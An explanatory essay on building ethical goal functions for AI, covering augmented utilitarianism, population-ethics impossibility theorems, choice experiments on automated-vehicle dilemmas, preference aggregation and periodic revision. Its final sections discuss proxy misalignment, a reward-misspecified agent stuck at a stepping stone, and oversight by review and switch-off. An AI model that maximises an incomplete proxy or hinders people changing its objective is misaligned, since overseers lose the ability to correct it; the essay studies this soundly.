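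Even an empty framework makes ethical assumptions, however. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that nothing AI experts design is value neutral, and that terms such as "utility function" carry assumptions about what values are and how to weigh them. Augmented utilitarianism assumes, among other things, that ethics should be built from living people's reactions and that a machine should maximise a number derived from them. Someone who believes that a minority's rights don't depend on how the majority feels would object to that before any values were filled in. Aliman and Kester do let laws constrain the function from outside, so a ban on discrimination could overrule the residents' unease, but the minority's protection would then come from the law rather than the framework.

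Aliman and Kester propose letting people experience a future situation in simulation before they score it, because people often predict badly how much they will like one. This addresses ill-informed reactions better than prejudiced ones. It could correct a resident who wrongly expects to dislike a new tram line. It would do less about a resident who is prejudiced against her new neighbours and correctly expects to dislike them, since she has no mistaken forecast to correct.

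The evolutionary origin of moral reactions raises a deeper doubt about them in general. If natural selection favoured certain reactions because they helped our ancestors survive, our having them is only weak evidence that they are correct. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply arguments of this kind to AI alignment. They favour a parliamentary approach, which gives weight to several moral views. The non-normative answer doesn't remove the doubt, because a society that fills the scaffold with its own reactions still needs some reason to trust them.

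Aliman and Kester concede that society can only approximate an ethical goal function, because nobody can ask people about every possible future. This limit matters a great deal for perverse instantiation. If people have considered the electrodes, their disgust is part of the function and the plan gets a low score. But the machine has to score a plan no one has thought of by its resemblance to plans that people have considered, and that score may be badly wrong.

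A planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find plans that the goal function overrates. For example, people might rate each of 1,000 plans at 50 if they understood them, while the function scores 990 of them accurately and overrates the other ten by 30 points. The planner would always pick one of those ten, even though the function is accurate for 99 per cent of the plans. Adding perceivers and actions to the function should make such errors rarer, but the planner will still favour any overrated plans that remain. Society can correct an overrated plan at the next revision only if the damage is reversible.

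### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions. He thinks the debate about whom a self-driving car should hit has received too much attention, because cars will very rarely face that choice knowingly. He is more concerned with systems that allocate doctors' time, assess the risk that defendants pose, or control weapons, since these regularly trade some people's lives and welfare against others'.

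His argument starts from theorems in population ethics. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, presents a simple one, which is easiest to follow with some invented numbers:

| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Mixed | 100 at 91 and 10,000 at 1 | 19,100 | 1.9 |
| Large | 10,100 at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |

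Mixed seems better than Small, because the original hundred are better off and the others have lives worth living. Large seems better than Mixed, because the same number of people share a higher total of wellbeing equally. But Small seems better than Large, because a hundred excellent lives seem better than any number of lives that are barely worthwhile. A utility function would need U(Mixed) > U(Small), U(Large) > U(Mixed) and U(Small) > U(Large), and no three numbers can satisfy all three. Anyone who writes a utility function must therefore override at least one of these judgements. Arrhenius has proved similar results from much weaker assumptions, so rejecting one judgement does not easily avoid the problem.

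Eckersley considers several responses to the theorems. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. Trading total welfare against average welfare at a fixed rate also fails, since a rate that seems sensible for today's population could let the total outweigh the average in a much larger one. Designers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree about which to accept. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) argues that none of the theorems relies on assumptions so secure that their conflict should make us distrust moral intuition in general. On this view, a philosopher can give up the weakest assumption, but a hospital or an army would still need the political authority to do so.

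Eckersley proposes making the machine uncertain. One version lets it treat some options as incomparable. In the example above, it would have to leave at least two of the three comparisons undecided, because any two firm judgements determine the third. If it ranks Mixed above Small and Large above Mixed, it must also rank Large above Small. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, likewise sees vagueness about value as a promising way to escape the theorems, or at least soften them.

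In the other version, the machine gives each judgement a probability. Every ranking of the three populations violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. In a cycle of n + 1 judgements, at least one must have a probability of violation of 1/(n + 1) or more.

An uncertain machine still has to act. It could wait, ask a person, search for a clearly better option or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Aliman and Kester object strongly to choosing at random, which they compare to throwing dice. They accept uncertain functions only if the machine refers the hard cases to people. This may suit a hospital planning its budget over months, but a weapon that has to respond within seconds can't wait for an answer.

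### Whether the conflict returns

Aliman and Kester first replied to the theorems in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*. They accepted the theorems as sound but denied that these count against ethical goal functions. Their reason comes from augmented utilitarianism. The theorems concern rankings of populations from no particular person's point of view. A function that depends on mental states assigns a value to the change from Small to Large, or from Mixed to Large, as a particular person imagines it, rather than to Large itself. These changes have different starting points, so their values don't have to fit into a single ranking.

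This reply works for separate choices. But if a government has to choose between policies that would lead to Small, Mixed or Large, all the transitions start from the same state. One person's function then gives each option a number, and the resulting order must violate one of the three judgements.

Arrhenius shows that the problem doesn't depend on ranking outcomes. He restates the judgements as claims about which choices are wrong and adds a fourth population, here 10,100 people at 3. Choosing Large is now wrong, because the fourth population has the same number of people and all of them are better off. If choosing Large is wrong, so is choosing Mixed, which is less equal and has a lower average. If choosing Mixed is wrong, so is choosing Small, which lacks the additional worthwhile lives and leaves the hundred worse off. And if choosing Small is wrong, so is choosing any population with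 very low welfare, including the fourth. Every option is then wrong, although surely a person must be able to avoid acting wrongly.

Each of these steps holds only "other things being equal", so it sets aside broken promises, violated rights and similar considerations. Aliman and Kester could object that other things are seldom equal, because real populations come about through particular actions. That is a good answer when those actions include genocide, but a weaker one when the choice is between, say, two long-term housing policies that harm nobody now alive but lead to populations of different sizes.

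The reply therefore succeeds only in part. A function that depends on mental states can exist, but Eckersley claimed only that utility functions must override some strong moral intuition. Augmented utilitarianism uses people's reactions to the actual case to decide which intuition to override. Arrhenius suggests that if moral judgements are attitudes and not beliefs, we might be justified in worrying less about conflicts between intuitions, partly because they are remote from practical life. Moberger replies that we would need an independent reason to worry less. A machine that acts on the function would also make the conflicts less remote.

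The conflict can also recur between perceivers who are each consistent. Suppose Ann ranks Large above Mixed above Small, Ben ranks Small above Large above Mixed, and Cem ranks Mixed above Small above Large. By two votes to one, they prefer Mixed to Small, Large to Mixed and Small to Large, which is the original cycle. Adding up their utilities would break the cycle, but only if the utilities are comparable between people, and the result would still go against someone's judgement.

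Weighing preferences across time is difficult because only people alive now can be perceivers. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present. Regularly revising the goal function gives later generations a say, but it can also lead a society step by step to an outcome it once rejected. The people of Small might approve a move to Mixed, since all of them gain. After the next revision, the 10,000 poorer people of Mixed might outvote the other hundred and approve a move to Large. Each generation would have followed its own goal function, but the result would be the population that the first generation judged worse than its own. Going back would be hard because 10,000 people would have to disappear, and the people of Large would find that repugnant too.

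## Measuring and combining what people want

A goal function needs numerical weights, but few people could say offhand how much a cyclist's minor injury should count against a ten-minute delay. Researchers can instead ask people to choose between options, then infer weights that would explain their choices. They then have to combine the answers of many people, who disagree, into a single function.

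### How choices reveal weights

In a *discrete choice experiment*, each question describes two or more options by their attributes, such as delay or injury, and the participant picks one. The researchers assume that every option has a value V, which is a weighted sum:

V = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the amount of one attribute, and each b is its weight. People don't always pick the option with the higher V, because they get tired or care about something the description leaves out. The *multinomial logit model* therefore converts the values into probabilities. With two options, the probability that a person picks A is:

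P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Here exp(V) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. P(A) is 50 per cent if the two values are equal, 73 per cent if A's value is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2.

Researchers find the weights by applying the formula in reverse to people's choices. Suppose two trips are identical except that one takes ten minutes longer, and 73 per cent of people pick the shorter one. A ten-minute delay then lowers V by 1. Suppose also that 88 per cent would accept the ten-minute delay over a punctual trip that leaves a cyclist with a minor injury. The delayed trip's V must therefore be higher by 2, so the injury lowers V by 3, as much as half an hour's delay. Researchers can use these weights to predict answers to new questions. If sparing the cyclist took twenty minutes, 73 per cent of people should still choose the delay. Real surveys vary several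 attributes at once, and software searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Gros and colleagues used this method for automated vehicles because people often struggle to put their preferences into words. They acknowledge that choices on paper may differ from choices in real traffic. A participant who finds a question too complicated may also use a shortcut, such as always avoiding the worse injury, and the researchers may then mistake this for a full set of values.

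According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the Moral Machine experiment used an online platform to collect millions of forced choices about whether a self-driving car should swerve or continue. The dilemmas put humans or animals at risk, and the humans varied in age, sex, fitness and social status. Across cultures, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In another survey that the article covers, participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the most well-being. Gros and colleagues argue that most earlier work identified what matters to people without estimating how much weight each factor carries and testing whether those weights predict choices.

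### A measured function for automated vehicles

For their 2025 experiment, Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people, mostly students, on a Dutch university campus and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant answered 24 of 30 questions. Each question offered two possible actions by the car and the option of no action. Short texts described the results by six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the harmed person's responsibility for the danger, that person's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. Age represents the "fair innings" principle that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years of life.

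The main survey never asked participants to choose between an option with death or severe injury and one with minor or no injury, because they would have avoided the worse injury and revealed little about the other attributes. The finished function classes death and severe injury as high harm, and minor injury and no injury as low harm. If only one option is low harm, the car takes it. This rule reflects what people did in a pilot study with ten participants, but the main survey could not test it. If both options are in the same group, the car compares their weighted sums, using one set of weights for *critical* scenarios (high harm) and another for *non-critical* ones (low harm).

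The table gives the estimated weights in the same order as the levels listed. A negative weight counts against an option, and a dash marks a level that did not occur.

| Attribute and levels | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none, minor injury, severe injury, death | –, –, 0.45, −0.70 | 1.09, −0.03, –, – |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe | –, –, −0.99, −1.54 | 0.02, −0.19, −0.53, −1.99 |
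| Harmed person's responsibility: full, partial, none, victim of external factors | 0.00, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | −0.23, −0.34, −0.72, −0.91 |
| Harmed person's age: 80 or over, 50–70, 20–49, child | 0.00, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | −0.48, −0.29, −0.63, −0.80 |
| Car's action: legal, minor infraction, moderate infraction, severe violation | 0.00, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | 0.02, −0.58, −0.65, −0.99 |
| Environmental harm: minimal, low, moderate, high | 0.00, 0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | −0.34, −0.32, −0.54, −1.00 |

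Most of the weights point in the expected direction. Participants were more averse to harming blameless people than those who had caused the danger, and to harming the young than the old. But the weights can combine to produce a startling result. Suppose the car can either stay within the law and kill a pedestrian, or briefly cross into a bus-only lane, a minor infraction, and leave the same pedestrian severely injured. Both outcomes are in the high-harm group, so the car compares weighted sums. If everything else is equal, the legal action has a value of −0.70 and the bus lane has a value of 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the car would obey the law and kill the pedestrian. If saving the pedestrian's life meant running a red light, a severe violation, the gap would be even wider (−0.70 against −1.42).

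Participants are unlikely to have wanted this, since all of them said that a car should always take physical harm into account. Imprecise estimates are a more likely cause. The weight on a minor infraction in critical scenarios has a standard error of 0.38, so its true value could easily be much smaller. In the same model, 13 pairs of estimates were so strongly correlated that the data could hardly separate one effect from the other. The model also gives a minor infraction more weight than a moderate one, which makes little sense. The results show that researchers can estimate an ethical goal function, but these particular weights are too unreliable to use in a car.

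Before testing how well the method predicts choices, Gros and colleagues simplified the two models from 23 and 25 parameters to about 14 each, which removed the estimates that were hardest to separate from one another. They then used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 2,088 answers into five parts and predicting the answers in each part with weights estimated from the other four. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices between the two actions, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The five results ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. These figures exclude the 3.4 per cent of answers in which participants chose no action.

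The test was fairly easy. Each part contained 417 or 418 answers, neither of which is a multiple of the 24 answers each participant gave, so the data for estimating the weights and the data for testing them must have included answers from some of the same people. The survey had only 30 questions, so the same questions almost certainly appeared in both sets too. The 63.8 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well the weights would predict the choices of new people or choices in new situations.

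Gros and colleagues also report that the fuller models fit the data well, with a rho-squared of 0.43 for critical scenarios and 0.46 for non-critical ones. A model that gives the three answers equal probability scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. But a model based only on how rarely people chose no action, with the other two answers equally likely, would already score about 0.25.

Disagreement among the participants also limits how accurate any single set of weights can be. If people split 65 to 35 on a question, one prediction for everyone can be right for at most 65 per cent of them. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. They found an alpha of 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. They attribute this to real differences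 in values rather than careless answers. That seems plausible, but it means the function describes an average that many participants would not share.

Four in five participants were between 18 and 24, nobody was over 54, and only 8 per cent travelled mainly by car. Older people, habitual drivers and people in other countries might produce different weights.

Written scenarios with outcomes that are certain also leave out much of what makes driving difficult. One participant commented, "I'd be more confident if I could see the situation." A real car could seldom predict with certainty that an action would cause a severe injury, so it would have to work with probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes an experiment using such probabilities, in which participants programmed their own car for a dilemma where it could drive towards pedestrians or towards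 a wall. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, from 10 to 90 per cent, they could choose always to protect one side or set the risk to the pedestrians at which the car should turn towards the wall.

The list of attributes may be incomplete too. Only 19 per cent of the participants in the Dutch survey were sure that the six attributes fully covered an automated vehicle's decisions, and some wanted to add harm to the car's occupants. Many were also uneasy about judging people by age, although age influenced their choices. A society that measured its weights with such a survey would have to decide whether the car should follow people's choices or the principles they endorse on reflection.

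### Experiencing a future before scoring it

People who read a written scenario have to predict how they would feel about the event. Aliman and Kester propose simulations that would let people experience it in the first person instead. These could be films or audio stories at first, and later use virtual or augmented reality.

The proposal draws on a distinction between two kinds of utility. A discrete choice experiment measures *decision utility*, the value that people's choices reveal. *Instant utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant a moment is while a person lives through it. Nobody can measure the instant utility of an event that hasn't happened, so Aliman and Kester use a person's feelings during the simulation as a substitute. They add these feelings up over time and across people:

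U(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Iₙ(t) is person n's *valence*, the pleasantness of her feelings at time t. The integral adds up her valence from the start of the simulation to the end, and the sum adds these totals for everyone who takes part. Suppose a woman watches a four-minute simulation of a new driving policy, and researchers measure her valence on a scale from −5 to 5. It is 2 for three minutes and −4 during a one-minute near miss, so her integral is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = 2.

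This scoring method has an obvious technical flaw, because a simulation's length affects its score. If the designers doubled the length of every scene and her feelings stayed the same, her score would rise to 4 even though the policy had not changed. They could avoid this by making every simulation equally long or by using the average valence, but they would still have to decide how much time to give the near miss.

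A more serious problem is that a pleasant experience is not always morally good. A simulation of an ambulance crew that does everything right but cannot save the patient would be distressing to watch, while a simulation of life with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres might be delightful. Aliman and Kester describe valence during a simulation only as a possible part of future well-being, which leaves room for other measures, but the integral has no term for approval or disapproval.

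People's moral answers also depend on how researchers present a scene. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared 103 people who saw schematic drawings of traffic dilemmas with 101 who saw the same dilemmas as 3D animations. Both groups rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. In non-critical scenarios, the animation group rated damage to the car as less relevant than the drawing group did (about 3.1 versus 3.8) and physical harm to people as more relevant (3.77 versus 3.58). In critical scenarios, the animation group rated the pedestrian's moral responsibility as more relevant (3.55 versus 3.12).

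The researchers interpret the pattern as a shift towards utilitarian thinking. The ratings for physical harm fit that interpretation, but those for responsibility fit less well, since a utilitarian is supposed to care about the harm and not about who deserved it. The two groups also took part about a year apart, and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and detail as well as movement, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered. Gros likewise concludes in her doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), that immersive formats promote reasoning about outcomes.

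If people answer differently when shown animations instead of drawings, someone has to decide which answers to use. The animations may have helped people understand the situations better, or may have alarmed them. When the scene was meant to be non-critical, 60 per cent of those who saw drawings recognised this, compared with 50 per cent who saw animations.

The 2019 proposal relied on first-person experience, but Kester and his co-authors avoided virtual reality in the animation experiment because it would have put participants in the place of the driver or a pedestrian, and they wanted impartial observers. A first-person simulation of a crash from the driver's seat could produce quite different weights from one seen from the pavement. If society used only one of them, whoever chose the viewpoint would influence the result.

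### Adding many people's answers

Since nobody could score every possible transition, Aliman and Kester propose an approximate function for each domain, such as road traffic, that adds up what people care about:

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a cluster of related measurements. For example, the number of crashes and the number of injuries would belong in one safety cluster, since a person who weighted them separately might count the same thing twice. The *preference function* fᵢⁿ describes how person n values different amounts of that cluster. If it is linear, every improvement in safety is worth the same to her. If it is concave, early improvements are worth more. With a square root, for example, a rise from 0 to 0.25 is worth as much as a rise from 0.25 to 1. The weight wᵢⁿ is the share of her concern that goes to the cluster, and each person's weights sum to 1.

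People first agree on how to judge whether the finished function works, for instance by society's satisfaction with the machines over time. They also agree on a list of measurable things that anyone may include. Each person then builds a personal function from that list, and the personal functions are added together. People don't need to agree on how to weight the items, but they must agree on the list, the method of combining functions and the test of success. Aliman and Kester compare this to a vote in which each person divides her vote among the things that matter to her.

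Suppose a town has to choose between two plans for its automated buses. Plan X scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed, while plan Y scores 0.5 and 0.9. Three residents with linear preference functions take part.

| Resident | Safety weight | Speed weight | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Emil | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Faye | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
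| Total | | | 1.79 | 2.02 |

Dora's value for plan X is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Plan Y has the higher total, so the town adopts it. Together, the three residents choose like one person with a safety weight of about 0.57, although none of them gives safety that weight.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Now suppose that Dora cares twice as much about the buses as Emil and Faye do, so her utilities should count on a scale twice as large. Her values become 1.66 for plan X and 1.08 for plan Y. The totals are then 2.62 for X and 2.56 for Y, so the town adopts plan X. The result changes once Dora's scale is about 1.8 times the others'.

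Dora's choices can't show which scale is right. She prefers X to Y on either scale and would accept the same gambles, because doubling all her utilities also doubles every expected utility. Her choices show the order and relative spacing of her preferences, but not how strong they are compared with Emil's. Ratings from 0 to 10 have the same problem, and so does the integral of valence, because it adds up feelings across people.

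A discrete choice experiment can mislead about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose Emil picks the shorter of two trips 73 per cent of the time and Faye picks it 88 per cent of the time. The logit model gives Faye twice as large a weight on delay as Emil. She may care more about delay, or she may answer more consistently. If someone estimated weights separately for each person and added them up, each person's influence would depend partly on how much attention they paid to the survey.

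Aliman and Kester require each person's weights to sum to 1, which avoids the need to measure how strongly people care. Everyone gets the same total weight, much as voters get equal votes in an election. This is a reasonable political principle, but it would treat a blind pedestrian's dependence on safe buses like a commuter's mild preference for fast ones. All preference functions must also have the same range. Otherwise, Dora could double her influence by choosing the preference function 2x while the others used x, even though her weights still summed to 1.

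Multiplying utilities instead of adding them removes the effect of scale. In the original example, the product is 0.83 × 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.19 for X and 0.54 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.30 for Y. Doubling Dora's utilities doubles both products, so Y still wins. But the result now depends on where each person's scale starts. If Dora's starts at 0.5, the lowest score she could accept, her utilities become 0.33 for X and 0.04 for Y. The products are then about 0.08 for X and 0.02 for Y, so X wins.

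The town could also settle for an incomplete ranking. In economics, a *social welfare function* combines individuals' welfare into a judgement about society. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use such functions to describe an ideal, but they consider it unattainable in practice and argue that AI systems will have to work with a partial ordering of social preferences. One such ordering ranks a plan above another only if everyone prefers it, which requires no comparison between people. A plan that scored 0.9 for both safety and speed would rank above X and Y because all three residents would prefer it. But this ordering leaves the choice between X and Y undecided, as it does most political choices.

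### Minorities and people nobody asked

When utilities are simply added up, a minority can lose every time. Imagine a town with ten residents like Dora and ninety like Emil. If the town chooses plan Y over plan X, each of the ten loses 0.29 and each of the ninety gains 0.26. Plan X would win only if the ten residents' utilities counted about eight times as much as the others'. If the town faced a similar choice every year, the same ten people would lose each time, however strongly they felt. A legal minimum of 0.6 for safety could protect them by ruling out plan Y.

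A minority can also lose at an earlier stage, when people agree on the list of things that anyone may include. If the gap between the bus and the kerb is left off because most residents never think of it, a wheelchair user can't give it any weight, even though nobody has outvoted her.

Averages can hide deep divisions in a society. If half of a sample strongly favours sparing the young and the other half strongly opposes any distinction by age, the average weight given to age falls somewhere in between and matches neither group's view. Gros and colleagues suggest dividing participants into groups with similar values and estimating a goal function for each. This would make the disagreement visible, but cars on the same road can't follow every group's function at once. Aliman and Kester later proposed letting users of small-scale systems fill in their own moral models. A household robot, for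 example, could follow one family's preferences, as long as its actions affected nobody else.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish between *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and *social alignment*, in which it also takes into account everyone else it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that increases engagement on a social network, as its operator wants, but also increases political polarisation, which harms other people. An ethical goal function aims at social alignment, so surveying only a car's buyers or passengers would be too narrow.

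The role in which people answer also matters. According to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people are likely to have more self-serving preferences for their own car than for automated cars in general. A survey of customers may therefore produce a different function from a survey of citizens. The choice experiment in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) had 1,032 Korean respondents, far more than the Dutch one, but it studied how a car's ethical programming, accident liability and safety performance affected people's willingness to adopt the car. The results are useful to a manufacturer but don't establish what pedestrians would accept.

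Researchers can easily miss the people affected by a decision. Participants in the Dutch survey judged whether a car should protect a child or someone over 80, but none belonged to either group. A larger sample could include people over 80. Young children and people not yet born can't take part, so someone would have to represent them.

### Functions written by experts

Having everyone in a society build personal functions for every domain would take a long time. Aliman and Kester therefore allow a group of representative experts from several disciplines, including legislators, to write a function that imitates the one society would have produced.

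*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* describes how specialists might specify preferences for automated driving. It presents a general tree of objectives, explores ways to measure them, and provides utility functions that governments, manufacturers or passengers could adapt. Experts can also notice contradictions that a survey misses. For example, any expert would presumably object to a function that makes a car let a pedestrian die rather than briefly enter a bus lane.

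But experts may also mistake their own values for society's, and they can't tell whether their function matches society's unless someone measures what people prefer. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some scholars advocate a hybrid approach that combines laypeople's moral intuitions with expert judgement. In the Dutch case, experts could require that preventing a death always outweigh a minor traffic offence and then use the survey to estimate the remaining weights. They could also test the resulting function on new people and situations before anyone used it in a car.

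No survey or panel of experts can list every option in advance. In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester cite the physicist David Deutsch's objection that people make decisions partly by creating new options, not just by selecting from existing ones with a fixed formula. A survey participant who has to choose whether a car should hit a child or an old man can't propose a lower speed limit on that street, although she might prefer it to both.

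## Revising the goal function at intervals

The survey participant who wanted a lower speed limit rather than a choice between two victims could propose that limit in the next round of the socio-technological feedback loop, when society revises its goal function.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a town wants to run its automated buses on a goal function. The residents first agree on a measure of success, such as their average satisfaction with the buses on a scale from 0 to 10. They then write the function and test it in simulated journeys. If nothing alarming happens, the buses go into service. After a fixed period, the town measures satisfaction, compares it with what the residents had hoped for and revises the function. The town might give safety more weight, or add a term for the gap between the bus and the kerb because wheelchair users have complained about it. The buses run on the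 new version until the next review.

The residents choose the measure before the results are in, so that a council that favours fast buses can't pick whichever measure makes speed look good. Besides satisfaction, Aliman and Kester suggest measuring well-being, or how strongly people perceive the machine as an agent that harms someone vulnerable.

Such measures can show that there is a problem without identifying its cause. If satisfaction falls from 7.2 to 6.5, the residents may dislike the new weights, or they may be angry that fares went up in the same year. The town could find out by introducing the new function on half of its routes first.

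Aliman and Kester believe that the loop could also improve a society's ethics over time, which they call dynamic ethical enhancement. They imagine a stable society in which everyone has a high level of well-being and machines work to promote it. People there would have more similar experiences and surroundings, so their moral judgements might move closer together, and one function would suit more of them. Revision would then become easier with each round, although people's views might also converge because the machines had influenced them.

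### The comparison with elections

Aliman and Kester compare the updates to regular votes. The comparison is apt because people can replace a function they dislike without proving it wrong, and they know when their next chance will come. But elected politicians can respond to events between elections, while a goal function keeps the same weights until someone rewrites it, so a long gap between updates is riskier than a long gap between elections.

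Democracies also have rules about how long a term lasts and who can call an early election. Aliman and Kester have not yet specified how long the interval between revisions should be, what would justify an early revision, such as a certain number of deaths, or who would decide that one was necessary. A government that could call a revision at any time might wait until public opinion favoured its own weights, as some prime ministers do with early elections.

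Nobody seems to have run a full round of the loop. In 2019, Aliman and Kester left the first experiments to future work. Gros and colleagues proposed placing their measured function in the loop, but its weights come from a single survey and were not used to drive a car. Even without a car, researchers could repeat the survey after a few years to see how much the weights had changed.

### Why settled preferences still need revision

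In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester argue that goal functions should be open to revision even if nobody's preferences change. They follow Karl Popper, who held that all human knowledge is fallible, and conclude that any framework for controlling AI must be "updatable-by-design". Even a person who claims to know the objective moral truth can't predict that she will never change her mind, because she can't predict what she will learn. They add that nobody has to prove the first function right, since no such proof is possible. Using an unproven function is easier to accept for bus routes than for weapons, where a faulty first version could kill people before anyone revised it.

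*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a mathematical case for revision. In its model, a person has fixed preferences over several attributes of the world, and her true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person can describe only some of the attributes to the robot, so it maximises a *proxy*, a goal function that omits the rest.

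Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the system's scores on these four. Because users have limited attention, the squared scores can't add up to more than 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity takes a lot of resources to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

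Suppose the scores start at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, and none can fall below 0. Each month, the system adds one point each to revenue and engagement by diverting attention equally from diversity and well-being.

| Month | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
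| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Final state | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For four months, the system does what the designer wanted. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses only 3 of the 100 available units, so the system gains a lot of revenue for a small loss of diversity. Raising a score from 6 to 7 uses 13 units, and by then the system is giving up more than it gains. True utility returns to its starting level after six months and ends below it. A designer who watched only the proxy would miss this decline because the proxy keeps rising.

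Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of decline is unavoidable under two conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with a true utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A robot that fully optimises an incomplete proxy then pushes true utility below u, whichever attributes the designer included. True utility can end up lower the further the omitted attribute can fall.

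The first condition holds, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less extra utility for the resources it uses. This assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and resource use, and that every increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources. If the condition fails, one can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can maximise without driving true utility permanently below a given level. The theorem is about the long run, so it doesn't predict how soon a particular system will start to do harm.

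A function can also fail because of something it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to its real goal. Moving on to the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward, so it stays at the stepping stone. A bus company could make a similar mistake by rewarding its buses for being ready at a stop, which is useful only because passengers want to travel.

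### Updating the function while the machine runs

In the second part of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person intervene at regular intervals. At each review, she sees what the robot has done so far. She can then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Regular reviews alone do not guarantee any benefit. In the worst case, the robot acts before the first review and destroys a great deal of an attribute that the goal function omits for a tiny gain in one that it includes. Because of this risk, the person's safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

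Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the included ones. The person also has to choose the included attributes by their *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the attribute's score and C measures the use of resources. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with score s is 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start at 0.5, and diversity and well-being at about 0.07. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its state at the last review. At the next review, the person recalculates the sensitivities and changes the proxy if their order has changed.

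The designer in the example happened to begin with the right two attributes. After four months, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so no pair is better than another and the designer should stop the system. With monthly reviews, the designer would stop it when true utility is 20, or at worst notice the drop to 19.5 a month later. With reviews every six months, the designer would find at the first review that true utility had fallen back to 16, where it started.

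The guarantee requires the robot to work slowly enough that, between reviews, it cannot move the world outside the region where the proxy is reliable. The furthest it can move the world in that time is its top speed multiplied by the time between reviews. The robot must also not hinder the person from changing its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting a system's optimisation power to reduce the risk from a misspecified objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, imperfect rationality and disagreements between people to future work, though any real society would have all three.

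The model also assumes that the person knows everything she cares about and can see how much of it there is, even if she can't describe it all to the robot. This assumption is harder for an ethical goal function to meet. The people who write a real function may have omitted noise because they never thought of it, and they will discover the mistake only if their measure of success picks up the loss. This is a good reason to ask residents how satisfied they are in general, as well as checking the goods already in the function.

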